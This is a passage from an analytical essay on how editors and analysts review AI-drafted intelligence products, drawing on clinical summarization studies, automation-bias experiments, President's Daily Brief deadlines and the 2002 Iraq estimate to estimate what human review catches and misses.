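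Rewording the question or taking a vote among several answers didn't fix this. Making the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help, because a question like "does the note mention the allergy?" gives the model something specific to look for. The more sensitive of two methods built this way still detected only 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of intact ones. Both methods failed when the omitted fact was still mentioned in passing elsewhere in the note. A reviewer therefore learns almost nothing when a second model reports that a draft has no gaps.

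Lin and colleagues instead trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would have included in the summary. For a new patient, their software takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences and checks which of them the AI's summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed the ten strongest candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, 5.6 of the ten were real omissions according to at least one clinician, compared with 3.3 when a general-purpose model was used to judge importance. The check takes less than 20 seconds and costs no more than 13 cents per summary.

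An intelligence agency has decades of finished products and could train a similar tool on them. But the tool would learn what analysts have usually included, so if they have usually ignored fuel clerks, it would rank fuel clerks low. It would be good at finding departures from normal practice but would often miss a report that matters because it is unlike the others.

### One vital report among 185

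Suppose 200 reports arrive overnight and a model drafts a product that cites 15 of them. One of the other 185 is vital, but the reviewer doesn't know it exists.

Suppose one of the 185 uncited reports belongs in the draft. If the reviewer opens uncited reports at random, the chance of finding it is the number opened divided by 185. Opening 20 reports takes 40 minutes at two minutes each and gives an 11 percent chance. For an 80 percent chance, the reviewer would need to open 148, which takes four hours and 56 minutes. Reading the remaining 37 would take only another 74 minutes.

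Sampling works better when a draft has left out a lot. If three vital reports were among the 185, a reviewer who read 77 at random would have an 80 percent chance of finding at least one. A sample can show that a tool misses a lot, but it's a poor way to find a single gap in an otherwise good draft.

A reviewer can do better than a random sample by choosing which reports to open. The table compares three such searches with the random sample, assuming that reading a title takes ten seconds and writing any list takes five minutes. The numbers of reports opened are guesses.

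| Search | Reports opened | Time | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 148 | 4 hours 56 minutes | Any report, one time in five |
| Reports on points the reviewer expected to see | 30 | 65 minutes | Subjects nobody expected |
| Reports that contradict the draft | 12 | 29 minutes | Subjects the draft never raises |
| A second triage by someone else | 20 | 73 minutes | Reports with dull or vague titles |

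Only the random sample has a known chance of finding the vital report, which is 6 percent with 12 reports and 16 percent with 30. These chances are low, so the other methods don't have to be very good to beat them.

Before opening the draft, the reviewer lists the points they expect it to cover. After reading it, they search the reports it doesn't cite for each listed point it leaves out.

Looking for contradictions takes the least effort of the three, and I'd start there, because an omission does the most harm when it would have overturned a conclusion. The reviewer takes each main claim, writes down its opposite and searches for reports that support the opposite. Heuer recommended a related question for analysts who want to write that there is no evidence of something: if it were true, could they realistically expect to see evidence? In the Sarel case, the reviewer would look for signs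 that the navy had called off or postponed its exercise. A keyword search for "cancelled" would miss a call in which a clerk said the exercise was "off". A language model would probably find that call, because the reviewer would be asking it to look for something specific that is in the reports, rather than asking vaguely what the draft leaves out.

This search can't find a subject that the draft omits. If one of the 185 reports described a coup plot in the capital, nothing in a paragraph about Berth 4 would lead a reviewer to it.

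For a second triage, a colleague who hasn't seen the draft goes through the titles of all 200 reports and picks those that deserve reading. The reviewer then looks at the ones the draft doesn't cite. The two selections also allow a rough estimate of what both have missed, by a method that biologists use to count fish:

*worthwhile reports in total ≈ reports the draft cites × reports the colleague picks ÷ reports on both lists*

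If the draft cites 15 reports, the colleague picks 20 and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total of worthwhile reports is 15 × 20 ÷ 10, or 30. Together they found 25, so they probably missed about five. The method assumes that every pick was worthwhile and that the two chose independently. If both tend to skip dull titles, the true number is higher. A colleague who relies on the same triage software as the drafting tool isn't choosing independently.

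Flagging software could shorten any of these searches, but perhaps not by much. On the three sets of long documents that Bedi and colleagues tested, their software had to mark 62 to 72 percent of the source sentences. If that proportion held for 200 reports, the reviewer would have to look at 124 to 144 of them, hardly better than the random sample.

### What human analysts leave out

Comparing machine drafts with a perfect analyst would be unfair, because real analysts have limited time. Reading 200 reports at two minutes each takes six hours and 40 minutes, so an analyst with two hours to spare gets through only 60. A model can go through all 200 in minutes, so it can at least consider the vital report, even if the draft leaves it out.

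People leave out a lot even when they have all the information. Fox and colleagues had models check 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts of the consultations. Researchers had been using these notes as the standard for judging AI, yet every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger collection, 56 percent of all discrepancies, material or not, were missing facts. The audit was strict, though, and a concise note can properly leave some facts out.

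In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions. Six physicians had also written notes on those cases by hand, and 21 of the 36 handwritten notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The researchers took this to mean the items weren't very important. It could also mean that people overlook the same things that models leave out, which would make a human reviewer a weaker safeguard against omissions.

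Direct comparisons of AI and human summaries are mixed. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians gave the AI's summary of a patient's record a higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases, and in those cases they often praised it for not omitting important information. Google's analysts praised the AI's summary for including details in 41 percent of comparisons and faulted it for missing them in 35 percent. They still preferred the human summary 61 percent of the time, partly because the AI got so many facts wrong.

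A current model may well omit less than a busy analyst does, so an agency that adopted it might get more complete drafts on average. The agency as a whole could still miss more, because people in different offices skip different reports. Suppose five offices follow Sarel, and each has a 30 percent chance of reading the fuel clerk's complaint and recognizing its importance. If they choose what to read independently, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one of them can point out the gap when the draft is circulated. Now suppose all five rely on the same model, which has a 60 percent chance of picking out the complaint. Each office is now twice as likely to know about the complaint, but the chance that anyone notices it has fallen from 83 percent to 60.

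## Reviewing against a briefing deadline

Even the quickest useful search for missing reports takes about half an hour per draft, and an editor working toward a morning briefing may have less than that for the whole review. The President's Daily Brief (PDB), the intelligence summary that US agencies prepare for the president and a few senior officials, has the best-documented deadline of any intelligence product, so its timetable shows when reviewers work and how long they have.

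### From one morning to the next

*First Callers* (Treverton, 2013), a study for the CIA, sketches how the agency produced the PDB in about 1995. The CIA's *A Day in the Life of a PDB Briefer* describes a more recent morning from the point of view of an officer who briefs a cabinet secretary.

| Time | Production, about 1995 | A more recent briefer's day |
|---|---|---|
| Early morning, the day before | Staff hear how that day's briefings went and start choosing topics | |
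| Mid-morning to late afternoon | Staff ask offices for items while drafting goes on | |
| 8 p.m. | The CIA's head of analysis and its director get the draft, at home if necessary | |
| Overnight | Editing continues, and printing starts in the early hours | Wakes at 1 and reaches the office at 2:30 |
| 4 a.m. | | Has usually chosen what to present |
| 5 a.m. | | Authors start arriving to explain their pieces |
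| 5:30 a.m. | The book is ready | |
| 6 to 9 a.m. | Briefers take it to readers | Briefs the secretary at 8 |
| 9 to 9:30 a.m. | Briefers return and report reactions | Joins the feedback session |

The most senior reviewer didn't see the final text until it was almost too late to change it. William Webster, who directed the CIA under the first President Bush, recalled in Treverton's study that he reviewed the night draft just before bed, knowing that others would revise it until 4 a.m. He then tried to catch up on the changes in the car on the way to the president.

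A check covers only the wording that the reviewer saw. In *What I Learned Writing for the President's Daily Brief*, former CIA analyst Root describes many rounds of review on a tight deadline, for articles that often fill just one page. Edits in each round can undo an earlier check, and a language model can reword the whole page in seconds, even just before the deadline. Software could help by marking every sentence that has changed since someone last compared it with its source.

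The briefer is in a similar hurry. The officer in the CIA profile compares the job to mastering about 20 graduate-level essays in three hours, or nine minutes each. Briefers usually know only one or two regions well, so the authors' visits at 5 a.m. help a lot. But if an author began with a machine draft and never went through the queue, they may honestly give the wrong answer when the briefer asks what the piece leaves out.

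Some readers now want intelligence faster than an overnight cycle can supply it. A spokesperson quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Donald Trump and the President’s Daily Brief* said that the agencies inform President Trump "in real time", which would leave reviewers even less time.

Analysts were short of time long before language models. *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (Johnston, 2005), which drew on 345 interviews with analysts as well as focus groups and observation, reported time constraints and a focus on current production. Analysts said they were spending more of their time working merely as reporters. The study didn't count their mistakes, but their accounts suggest that a tool that took over routine write-ups would relieve a real burden.

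### Machine advice under time pressure

One would expect people in a hurry to lean harder on a machine. They often do, but it doesn't always make their work worse.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with timers that recommended a minute per puzzle. The table omits a group that got a mixture of the three arrangements.

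| When people saw the AI's advice | Accuracy, without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle | How often they gave the AI's answer when it wasn't the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 77%, 74% | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| After answering alone | 79%, 76% | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |
| Never | 66%, 51% | 86, 44 | |

When hurried, people who saw the advice straight away followed significantly more of the AI's poor recommendations. Yet their accuracy barely fell, and hurried people without the AI did far worse. At the speeds in the table, someone who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score roughly 22 points, compared with 22 puzzles and about 17 points for someone who answered alone before seeing it. These scores count a second-best answer as half a point.

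When reviewers are under time pressure and their decisions all matter equally, seeing the advice first is the better trade-off. It is a worse trade-off for an intelligence product, because some statements matter more than others.

Swaroop and colleagues' other experiment had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Among those who saw the advice first, timers didn't significantly increase reliance on poor advice (51 percent without them and 56 percent with them). This seems to be partly because people who had worked under a timer kept working quickly after it disappeared. A reviewer who learns the job under tight deadlines may likewise keep skimming when there is more time.

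In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. They had limited time for half the images. About 7 percent of the time, they gave up a correct estimate of their own for a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Average reliance on the AI rose under time pressure from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its figure. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The AI still improved accuracy overall.

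*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people judged whether pairs of faces, shown for two, five or ten seconds, belonged to the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time, and could change their answer. They changed it in 17.7 percent of the two-second trials and 14.8 percent of the ten-second ones. Final accuracy varied only from 77.6 to 79.8 percent across the three viewing times, so the average participant would have done better by accepting every verdict.

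Hua and colleagues found that time pressure did not significantly increase how often people accepted machine errors, but the test included only two machine errors at each speed. On those trials, accuracy fell by 44 percent after people saw the machine's verdict in the two-second condition and by 31 percent in the ten-second condition. The test was probably too small to detect an effect, so the result is weak evidence that there isn't one. People who said they were guessing were also several times as likely to switch to the machine's answer as people who said they were sure, whether the machine was right or wrong, and a reviewer who has had no time to read the sources is close to guessing.

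Older experiments disagree about how time pressure affects people's reliance on a machine. Rosbach and colleagues cite 2022 luggage-screening research by Rieger and Manzey as a case where people relied on a machine less when time was short. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. When the machine's advice came before their inspection, the shorter time lowered performance with or without the machine. When the advice came afterward, the shorter time hurt only the people working without it. This supports letting reviewers form their own view first even in a rush, though inspecting a suitcase is far quicker than reading a set of reports.

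Whether extra reliance helps depends mostly on how good the machine is. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), people used an automated aid to look for targets in a simulated drone task. Time pressure made them depend on the aid more, which improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes similar work by Rice and Keller, in which people with enough time tended to ignore a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Those who were hurried followed the aid and did at least as well as it did alone.

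Showing more of the machine's reasoning doesn't seem to compensate for a tight deadline. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice on which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. More information about the advice helped them use it accurately, but didn't offset the harm from the shorter time limit.

None of these people reviewed a written draft. Their decisions took seconds or about a minute, and everything they needed was on the screen. The closest experiment that involved reading is the council essay task by Zhi and colleagues, in which people with only ten minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start. In a real review, I expect most of the harm from time pressure to come simply from reviewers not opening some of the sources.

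### More drafts for the same editor

Suppose an editor has 240 minutes to check drafts. Each draft has 20 sourced statements, and each statement takes 1.5 minutes to check. With 8 drafts, the editor has 30 minutes for each, which is exactly enough to check every statement. If a drafting tool raises the number of drafts to 20, the editor has 12 minutes for each, which is enough to check 8 of its 20 statements.

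Suppose also that one statement in 25 is false and that a check finds a false statement 80 percent of the time. People caught wrong digits at about that rate in the emissions experiment, and they would catch subtler faults less often.

| | 8 drafts | 20 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Statements to check | 160 | 400 |
| Statements the editor checks | 160 | 160 |
| False statements in the drafts | 6.4 | 16 |
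| False statements that get through | 1.3 | 10.9 |
| Per product | 0.16 | 0.54 |

The editor works as hard and as well in both cases, but each product goes out with more than three times as many false statements. Checking all 20 drafts would take ten hours.

A more accurate model could make up for this. If only one statement in about 85 were false, each of the 20 products would carry the same 0.16 false statements as before. Keeping the total across all 20 at 1.3 would require a rate of one in about 210. Models may be able to achieve those rates, but an agency would have to measure its tool's error rate before counting on them. The 12 minutes also include no time for finding omissions, and a lower rate of false statements doesn't help with that.

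Faster drafting won't increase the volume of every product. The President's Daily Brief is short because the president has limited time to read it each morning, and faster drafting doesn't change that. Growth is more likely in the products below it, which go to more readers and have no natural limit. Intelligence officers faced a version of this problem when they considered publishing a daily newspaper for a few senior readers. According to CIA's *The National Intelligence Daily*, even four pages would have tripled what readers usually got, and producers wondered whether quality would fall and whether agencies could coordinate more material in less time.

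The same mismatch is appearing with AI. The Cipher Brief points out that an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds but still wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, someone to validate the sourcing or a manager to approve the product. It warns that speeding up one function can increase friction with the next. Managers who see a queue of finished-looking drafts will want to shorten the wait, much of which is review.

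### Where the saved time goes

In September 2026, the CIA's journal published *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay by Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence. Edmondson argues that when software favors work that is quick to produce and easy to read, analysts slowly find it harder to understand a subject in depth and to practice "epistemic restraint", which roughly means not claiming more than one knows. In Edmondson's view, this pressure comes from the structure of the systems, not from anyone's intent, and rarely shows up as an immediate error.

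This could happen to a reviewer without anyone lowering a standard. A system can count how many products an office released and how quickly, but those figures don't show an hour spent reading a draft and confirming it. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because a harm that rarely causes immediate errors won't appear in a log of errors. Edmondson wants analysts to state their choice of posture explicitly. An editor might do this by recording whether they checked a draft or only read it through.

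In War on the Rocks (2026), a practitioner warns that "The AI already checked that" is among the most dangerous phrases in an operations center. The human reviewer is still present but only confirms that the system has done its work.

However, time saved on drafting can go to checking. National Defense University's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2* argues generally for giving AI the tasks that depend on speed while people keep judgment and responsibility. An analyst who no longer spends three hours writing could use that time to read 90 reports at two minutes each, or to check 120 statements. If the number of products stayed the same, a draft ready at 2 p.m. rather than 8 p.m. would also reach reviewers during the working day.

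The climate scientists who began with AI drafts saved more than half the usual time and still added dozens of missing references, but they did not have another report waiting when they finished.

The experiment by Zhi and colleagues, the nearest thing to a direct test of how people use extra time, is less encouraging. When the time rose from 10 to 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot looked at many more documents while writing, but people who had it from the start looked at hardly any more. Those who lost the chatbot after the first ten minutes could have spent the remaining twenty on the documents, but apparently saw little reason to once they had a usable answer.

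No agency seems to have published figures on how its staff use the time that drafting tools save. Even if analysts used their three hours well, editors would still have a longer queue and no extra time to review it. An agency that wants more checking would have to assign it, for example by having the analyst check every statement before the draft moves on, or by limiting how many drafts an editor receives in a shift.

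### Twelve minutes before printing

Suppose it is 3:48 a.m., the briefing book goes to the printer at 4, and an editor has an unchecked 20-statement draft on Sarel. The editor can check some of it, cut it, label it as unreviewed, or hold it.

Checking fewer statements is the least disruptive choice, and it works better if the editor picks them carefully. If the editor picks eight of 20 statements at random, any particular false statement has only a 40 percent chance of being checked. The editor should start with whatever the conclusion depends on, such as whether the exercise is going ahead, and leave details like the depth of the berth for last. Software can compare numbers, dates and names beforehand. But the reader can't tell from the page whether the editor checked eight statements or all 20.

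Cutting avoids that, because a deleted statement can't mislead anyone. The editor checks eight statements and deletes the other twelve. The CIA's history of its newspaper notes that a booklet can grow or shrink with the day's production, while a four-page newspaper needs 7,000 words every day. An agency that wants its editors to cut shouldn't give them a fixed-length template.

But cutting can also create an omission. A hurried editor might well remove the fuel clerk, whose remark spoils a tidy paragraph. It's safer to cut the conclusion and keep the evidence against it:

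> Sarel's navy is closing Berth 4 to merchant ships for ten days, and two naval supply ships are there. A dock foreman says the navy wants the berth for its yearly exercise. A navy fuel clerk says the exercise is off and the ships are loading anyway. The reason is not yet clear.

A label makes sense when the reader needs information before anyone can check it, for instance because the ships may sail that morning. It should say specifically what was checked, for example "An editor has checked the berth closure against its source; no one has checked the rest." The notice that ICD 505 requires states only that AI was involved, so a reader could assume that someone had reviewed the draft as usual. Labels can also get lost when a briefer condenses a book into a 15-minute talk or another office copies only the paragraph.

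Holding the item gives time for a full check, and the delay may be short. In Treverton's account, briefers could come back with an answer later the same day or the next morning. But the answer may arrive after the decision. On CIA's *The Langley Files*, a former presidential briefer said that nothing is worse than a president asking, "did you not know I've already made the decision?"

I would cut first, since a reviewer can nearly always produce a short, checked paragraph in twelve minutes. Holding is right when someone might use force because of a claim nobody has verified, as commanders nearly did with the Chinese ship. When such a claim would also be an urgent warning if true, the briefer can raise it in person, say it is unverified, and have the analyst check it during the drive.

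An agency should decide before the night shift what editors do with statements they can't check in time. Editors are under pressure to pass them, because an editor who holds an item gets a phone call within the hour, while one who passes a false statement may never hear about it. If the rule is that unchecked statements are removed unless a named person signs for them, an editor working alone at night doesn't have to justify removing them.

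## Editors and other second readers

An analyst has usually approved a machine draft before an editor opens it. Even an editor who can find most of a draft's faults will probably find a much smaller share of the ones the analyst missed, because editors tend to be good at finding the same faults as analysts and have less of the reporting to work from.

### What two readers catch together

Suppose an analyst and an editor each catch 60 percent of faults, and their catches are statistically independent. The analyst misses 40 percent. The editor catches 60 percent of those, which is 24 percent of all faults, so together they catch 84 percent. If the editor instead catches only a fifth of what the analyst missed, the editor adds 8 percentage points and the total is 68 percent.

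Part of the shortfall arises because some faults are harder to catch than others, and the analyst has already corrected most of the ones the editor is good at finding. Suppose half the faults are easy, such as wrong digits, and each reader catches 90 percent of these but only 30 percent of the rest, for an average of 60 percent. Together they catch 99 percent of the easy faults and 51 percent of the hard ones, or 75 percent overall, even though neither has influenced the other.

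A second reader can also make the first one less careful. If the analyst relaxes a little because an editor will look at the draft anyway, the pair may do no better than a careful analyst alone.

| Assumption | Faults caught together |
|---|---|
| Each catches 60%, independently | 84% |
| The same, but half the faults are easy and half are hard | 75% |
| The editor finds a fifth of what the analyst missed | 68% |
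| The same, and the analyst catches only 50% | 60% |

An editor might catch a fifth of the false statements that the analyst missed, but almost none of the omissions. For example, an editor who opened all three reports cited in the Sarel paragraph still wouldn't see the fuel clerk's call.

### Residents and attending physicians

The nearest thing to a test of this two-stage process comes from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. When a patient goes home, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever takes over the patient's care. Its main part is the "hospital course", a short narrative of what happened during the stay. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) compared versions of this narrative written by AI and by doctors.

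The researchers picked 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. The patient's own clinicians had already written a narrative for each one, and the researchers generated another with a tool in the hospital's record system that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents (doctors still in training) volunteered as editors. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record, then three minutes to make each narrative complete, concise, cohesive and free of "confabulations", which here meant any error, including outright inventions. The researchers didn't tell them which version came from the AI.

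The main measure was how much of the text the residents changed:

*share edited = fewest single-character changes that turn the old text into the new one ÷ length of the longer text*

On average, the residents edited 31.5 percent of an AI draft and 44.8 percent of a physician's. The AI drafts were longer, and the number of characters changed (617 in the AI drafts and 782 in the physicians') did not differ significantly. The residents cut about as much from both kinds of draft, but added 197 characters to the AI's and 359 to the physicians'. Their edits also changed the meaning of the AI drafts about half as much, according to software that scores how similar two texts are.

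Light editing can mean that a draft was good or that its faults were hard to see. Small and colleagues took it mainly as a sign of quality. The next stage of the study supports that interpretation for completeness, but less so for accuracy.

Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, compared the two edited narratives, again without knowing which was which. Two of them judged each pair after reading the record for ten minutes, for 200 comparisons in all. They rated the AI version more complete by an average of 3 points on a scale from −10 to 10. The physicians' version scored about 1 point higher on freedom from confabulations. The attendings saw no difference in 129 comparisons, preferred the physicians' version in 52 (usually slightly) and preferred the AI's in 19. Overall scores were about equal.

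The attendings were judging texts that residents had already edited, so the residents had either missed the extra inaccuracies or introduced them. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. But nobody counted the errors in the original drafts, so we don't know what share of them the residents or the attendings caught.

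Most of the inaccuracies seem to have been minor. The attendings attributed many of them to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The tool's design probably caused the ordering errors. The models could not process a whole record at once, so the tool summarized individual notes, combined the summaries day by day, and worked largely from the differences between one day and the next. Newer models can process far more text at once, so these errors should now be less common.

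After the study, the hospital and its software supplier linked each fact in a draft to the clinical note behind it. The links should help with the inaccuracies that the attendings flagged, but not with omissions. Small told Becker's Hospital Review, in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, that users need to know what types of error AI makes and how convincing its text can be. The hospital also planned a randomized trial that would give the tool to some clinicians and not others, then compare the quality of the two groups' notes and the time spent on them.

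### How far the hospital resembles an intelligence office

In both settings, someone with access to the underlying record edits a draft in a hurry, and then a more senior person judges the result. An analyst with three minutes to edit a paragraph is in a similar position to the residents.

The attendings were much better equipped than a typical editor, though. They read the patient's record before judging the text, while an editor usually has only the draft and its citations. Like Google's security analysts, they also had a second account to compare it with. Without the record and the other account, they would probably have noticed fewer errors and hardly any gaps. But they only rated the texts. An editor who has one draft and can send it back might read more closely, or less closely if the next draft is waiting.

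Even well-equipped second readers disagreed. Two attending physicians who judged the same pair gave the same rating only 26 to 47 percent of the time, depending on which quality they were rating, though they were usually within one step on a five-step scale. The objections a draft receives may therefore depend a good deal on which editor reads it.

The favorable result on completeness may not hold even at other hospitals. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, an April 2025 Dutch study of 292 pairs, found that clinicians who didn't know who wrote each summary rated the AI summaries slightly less complete than the physicians' and about equally correct.

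A pilot at Stanford shows that a second reader may also be less worried about an error than the first. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 11 attending physicians used a tool based on Gemini 2.5 Pro for ten weeks. According to feedback on 100 discharge summaries reported by Stanford University (2026), 25 percent had omissions, 20 percent had inaccuracies and 2 percent had hallucinations. One summary described a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and that the oral drugs were a precaution for an unrelated condition. The physician rated this omission as likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers judged that it posed no risk.

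The physician on the ward probably had a better idea than the reviewers of what the next doctor would do with the sentence, though the reviewers may have been right. Likewise, when an analyst puts a missing report back into a draft, an editor who considers it clutter can overrule the analyst and undo a valid correction.

### Whether smooth prose hides weak thinking

Bad writing may help editors find weak reasoning in human drafts. An analyst who hasn't worked out why the navy wants Berth 4 may write a vague or tangled sentence about it, and an editor who has trouble following that sentence has found a weak point in the analysis. A language model can write just as smoothly from one doubtful source as from five good ones, so any editors who rely on this clue would lose it in machine drafts.

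This is conjecture, because no experiment seems to have given editors rough and polished drafts with the same faults and compared what they found. The NYU study offers a little indirect support, because its AI drafts varied much less in length than the physicians' did. The AI drafts averaged 282 words with a standard deviation of 31, while the physicians' averaged 226 with a standard deviation of 135. A reader of the physicians' drafts could at least notice that one was suspiciously short. However, the AI tool had a setting for preferred length, so some of the uniformity came from how the researchers set it up.

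The residents also edited the AI drafts less, even though they weren't told which drafts were the AI's. Some may have guessed. If most didn't, they weren't simply deferring to a machine, and either the quality or the polish of the text must explain the lighter editing.

Rough prose was probably never a very good clue to how well an analyst understood a subject, however, because writing skill doesn't always match understanding. Human editors also smooth out prose, so anyone who reads a draft after the first editor sees few of its original rough patches.

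### Two-person crews

Aviation researchers have tested whether two people resist a machine's mistakes better than one. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) compared pairs with people working alone on the flight simulator in which students had followed false instructions from an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA on the experiment describes 48 students who flew alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the map and gauges, and had a sheet of multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

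Having a partner made no significant difference. Across all the groups, students on average missed 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six false instructions.

Those averages are about 31 percent and 54 percent. If two people had watched independently, and either could have stopped a mistake, pairs should have missed only about 10 percent of the unannounced events, or 0.6 of the six. They should have followed about 29 percent of the false instructions, or 1.8 of the six. Improvements that large would have been hard to overlook, even with only 48 pairs.

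One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Other research has found that people try harder around others, so a second person could have helped instead. The multiplication problems may also have taken up the co-pilots' attention, much as a queue of other drafts takes up an editor's. In a related NASA simulation, pairs of professional pilots also showed automation bias, but no pilots flew alone for comparison.

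An editor has real advantages over a co-pilot. A flight crew watches the same instruments at the same moment and has seconds to react, while an editor reads after the analyst, can take longer, and can send a written question instead of interrupting someone who is flying. But the co-pilots had every fact they needed on the screen in front of them, and an editor may not.

### What a second reader answers for

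Agencies might try to prevent loafing by making people accountable. ICD 505 already makes staff answerable for work they derive from AI, but experiments on accountability have had mixed results.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in highly automated cockpits. Making some of them formally accountable did not significantly change how they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more, but this may only be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

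In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students had to identify targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable for the results. But BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which emphasizing to people that the final decision was theirs did not help, though showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did.

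People probably check more when they expect to answer for a particular result, while a general reminder of responsibility adds little, especially for professionals who already feel responsible. This is only a reasonable guess, because the studies used very different tasks and people. It suggests having the two readers of a machine draft sign for separate checks, since if both sign for "the product", each can assume the other has done the tedious part. The analyst could answer for whether each statement matches its source, and the editor for whether anything in the uncited reports contradicts the conclusion.

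### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

Intelligence agencies had problems with second readers long before they used AI to draft reports. In the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, US agencies jointly and wrongly judged that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. President George W. Bush asked the WMD Commission to explain the error, and its 2005 *Case Study* describes how review normally worked and what it missed.

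An estimate usually takes several months. The National Intelligence Council, which oversees estimates, reviews the draft and sends it to the agencies, whose representatives argue over it in meetings. A panel of outside readers, the council's managers and a board chaired by the CIA's director then review it in turn. The Iraq estimate had to be ready in about three weeks, and the agencies held one very long meeting instead of several. The commission concluded that the rush did not substantially affect the judgments, so the same people would probably have approved much the same text with more time.

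The people in that session did not know how heavily the section on biological weapons relied on one source, the fabricator "Curveball", or that the agencies had already identified another source as a fabricator. The Defense Department's human intelligence service had circulated the second man's reports and failed to recall them. One of its officers later attended the sessions to review Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations. His service had information that would have removed the man's claim from the speech, but the officer told the commission he hadn't realized that the material under discussion came from the same man.

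Opening the cited reports might not have settled the matter either, because analysts often couldn't tell from CIA reports whether several of them came from one source or from several. Similarly, the WMD Commission found that some articles in the President's Daily Brief attributed information to multiple sources without making clear that it rested very heavily on only one.

In another case, analysts gained confidence from a second opinion that wasn't an informed check. CIA analysts thought Iraq wanted certain aluminum tubes for enriching uranium, partly because the Army's rocket specialists had judged the tubes' specifications too exacting for rockets. Those specialists later told the commission that they hadn't known the specifications of the Iraqi rocket in question, the Italian rocket it copied or comparable American rockets.

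Editing even made the conclusions read as more certain than the agencies meant them to be. Officials had been preparing an unclassified paper on the same subject, and when they tried to make the two texts consistent, phrases such as "we assess" dropped out of the key judgments.

The review did bring out some doubts. The State Department's intelligence bureau, the Energy Department and the Air Force recorded dissents that were at least somewhat closer to the truth. But the wording "most agencies believe" obscured how little the majority agreed on. The CIA concluded from the tubes that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Energy's experts thought the tubes were for something else but reached the same conclusion from other purchases.

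The commission concluded that "most analysts were thinking the same thing". In terms of the two-reader arithmetic, the agencies had many readers who had little independence from one another. One chemical weapons specialist recalled that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq had little of a chemical program, until Curveball's claims about biological weapons moved them back toward their earlier view.

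The 2002 estimate on Iraq can't show how often human reviewers catch errors, since investigators studied it because it was wrong. It does show that bad claims could get past several layers of readers before AI drafting, so a fair comparison can't assume that those readers caught them reliably. The 2002 drafters had at least read reports on Iraq themselves, whereas someone reviewing an AI draft may not have read the underlying reports.

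Afterward, the National Intelligence Council began requiring collecting agencies to verify the reliability of any of their sources used in an estimate, and included collectors in the review from the start. That gives the draft a reader who knows something its writers don't. This is only a partial remedy, because analysts kept believing Curveball even after the CIA's collectors had passed on signs of trouble with him.

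An editor of machine drafts could also bring different knowledge by reading what the analyst didn't. Suppose a batch of drafts contains ten false statements and ten omissions, and the analyst has caught six of the false statements and two of the omissions. An editor who rechecks the cited statements and finds a fifth of the four remaining false ones catches 0.8 more errors on average. If the editor instead spends the same time reading the titles of uncited reports and finds a quarter of the eight remaining omissions, that adds two.

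## Measuring whether review catches anything

Most of the catch rates for analysts and editors in the examples so far are assumptions, so an agency has to measure its own. The most direct way is to give reviewers drafts with known faults and count how many of the faults they find.

### Sign-offs, hours and edits

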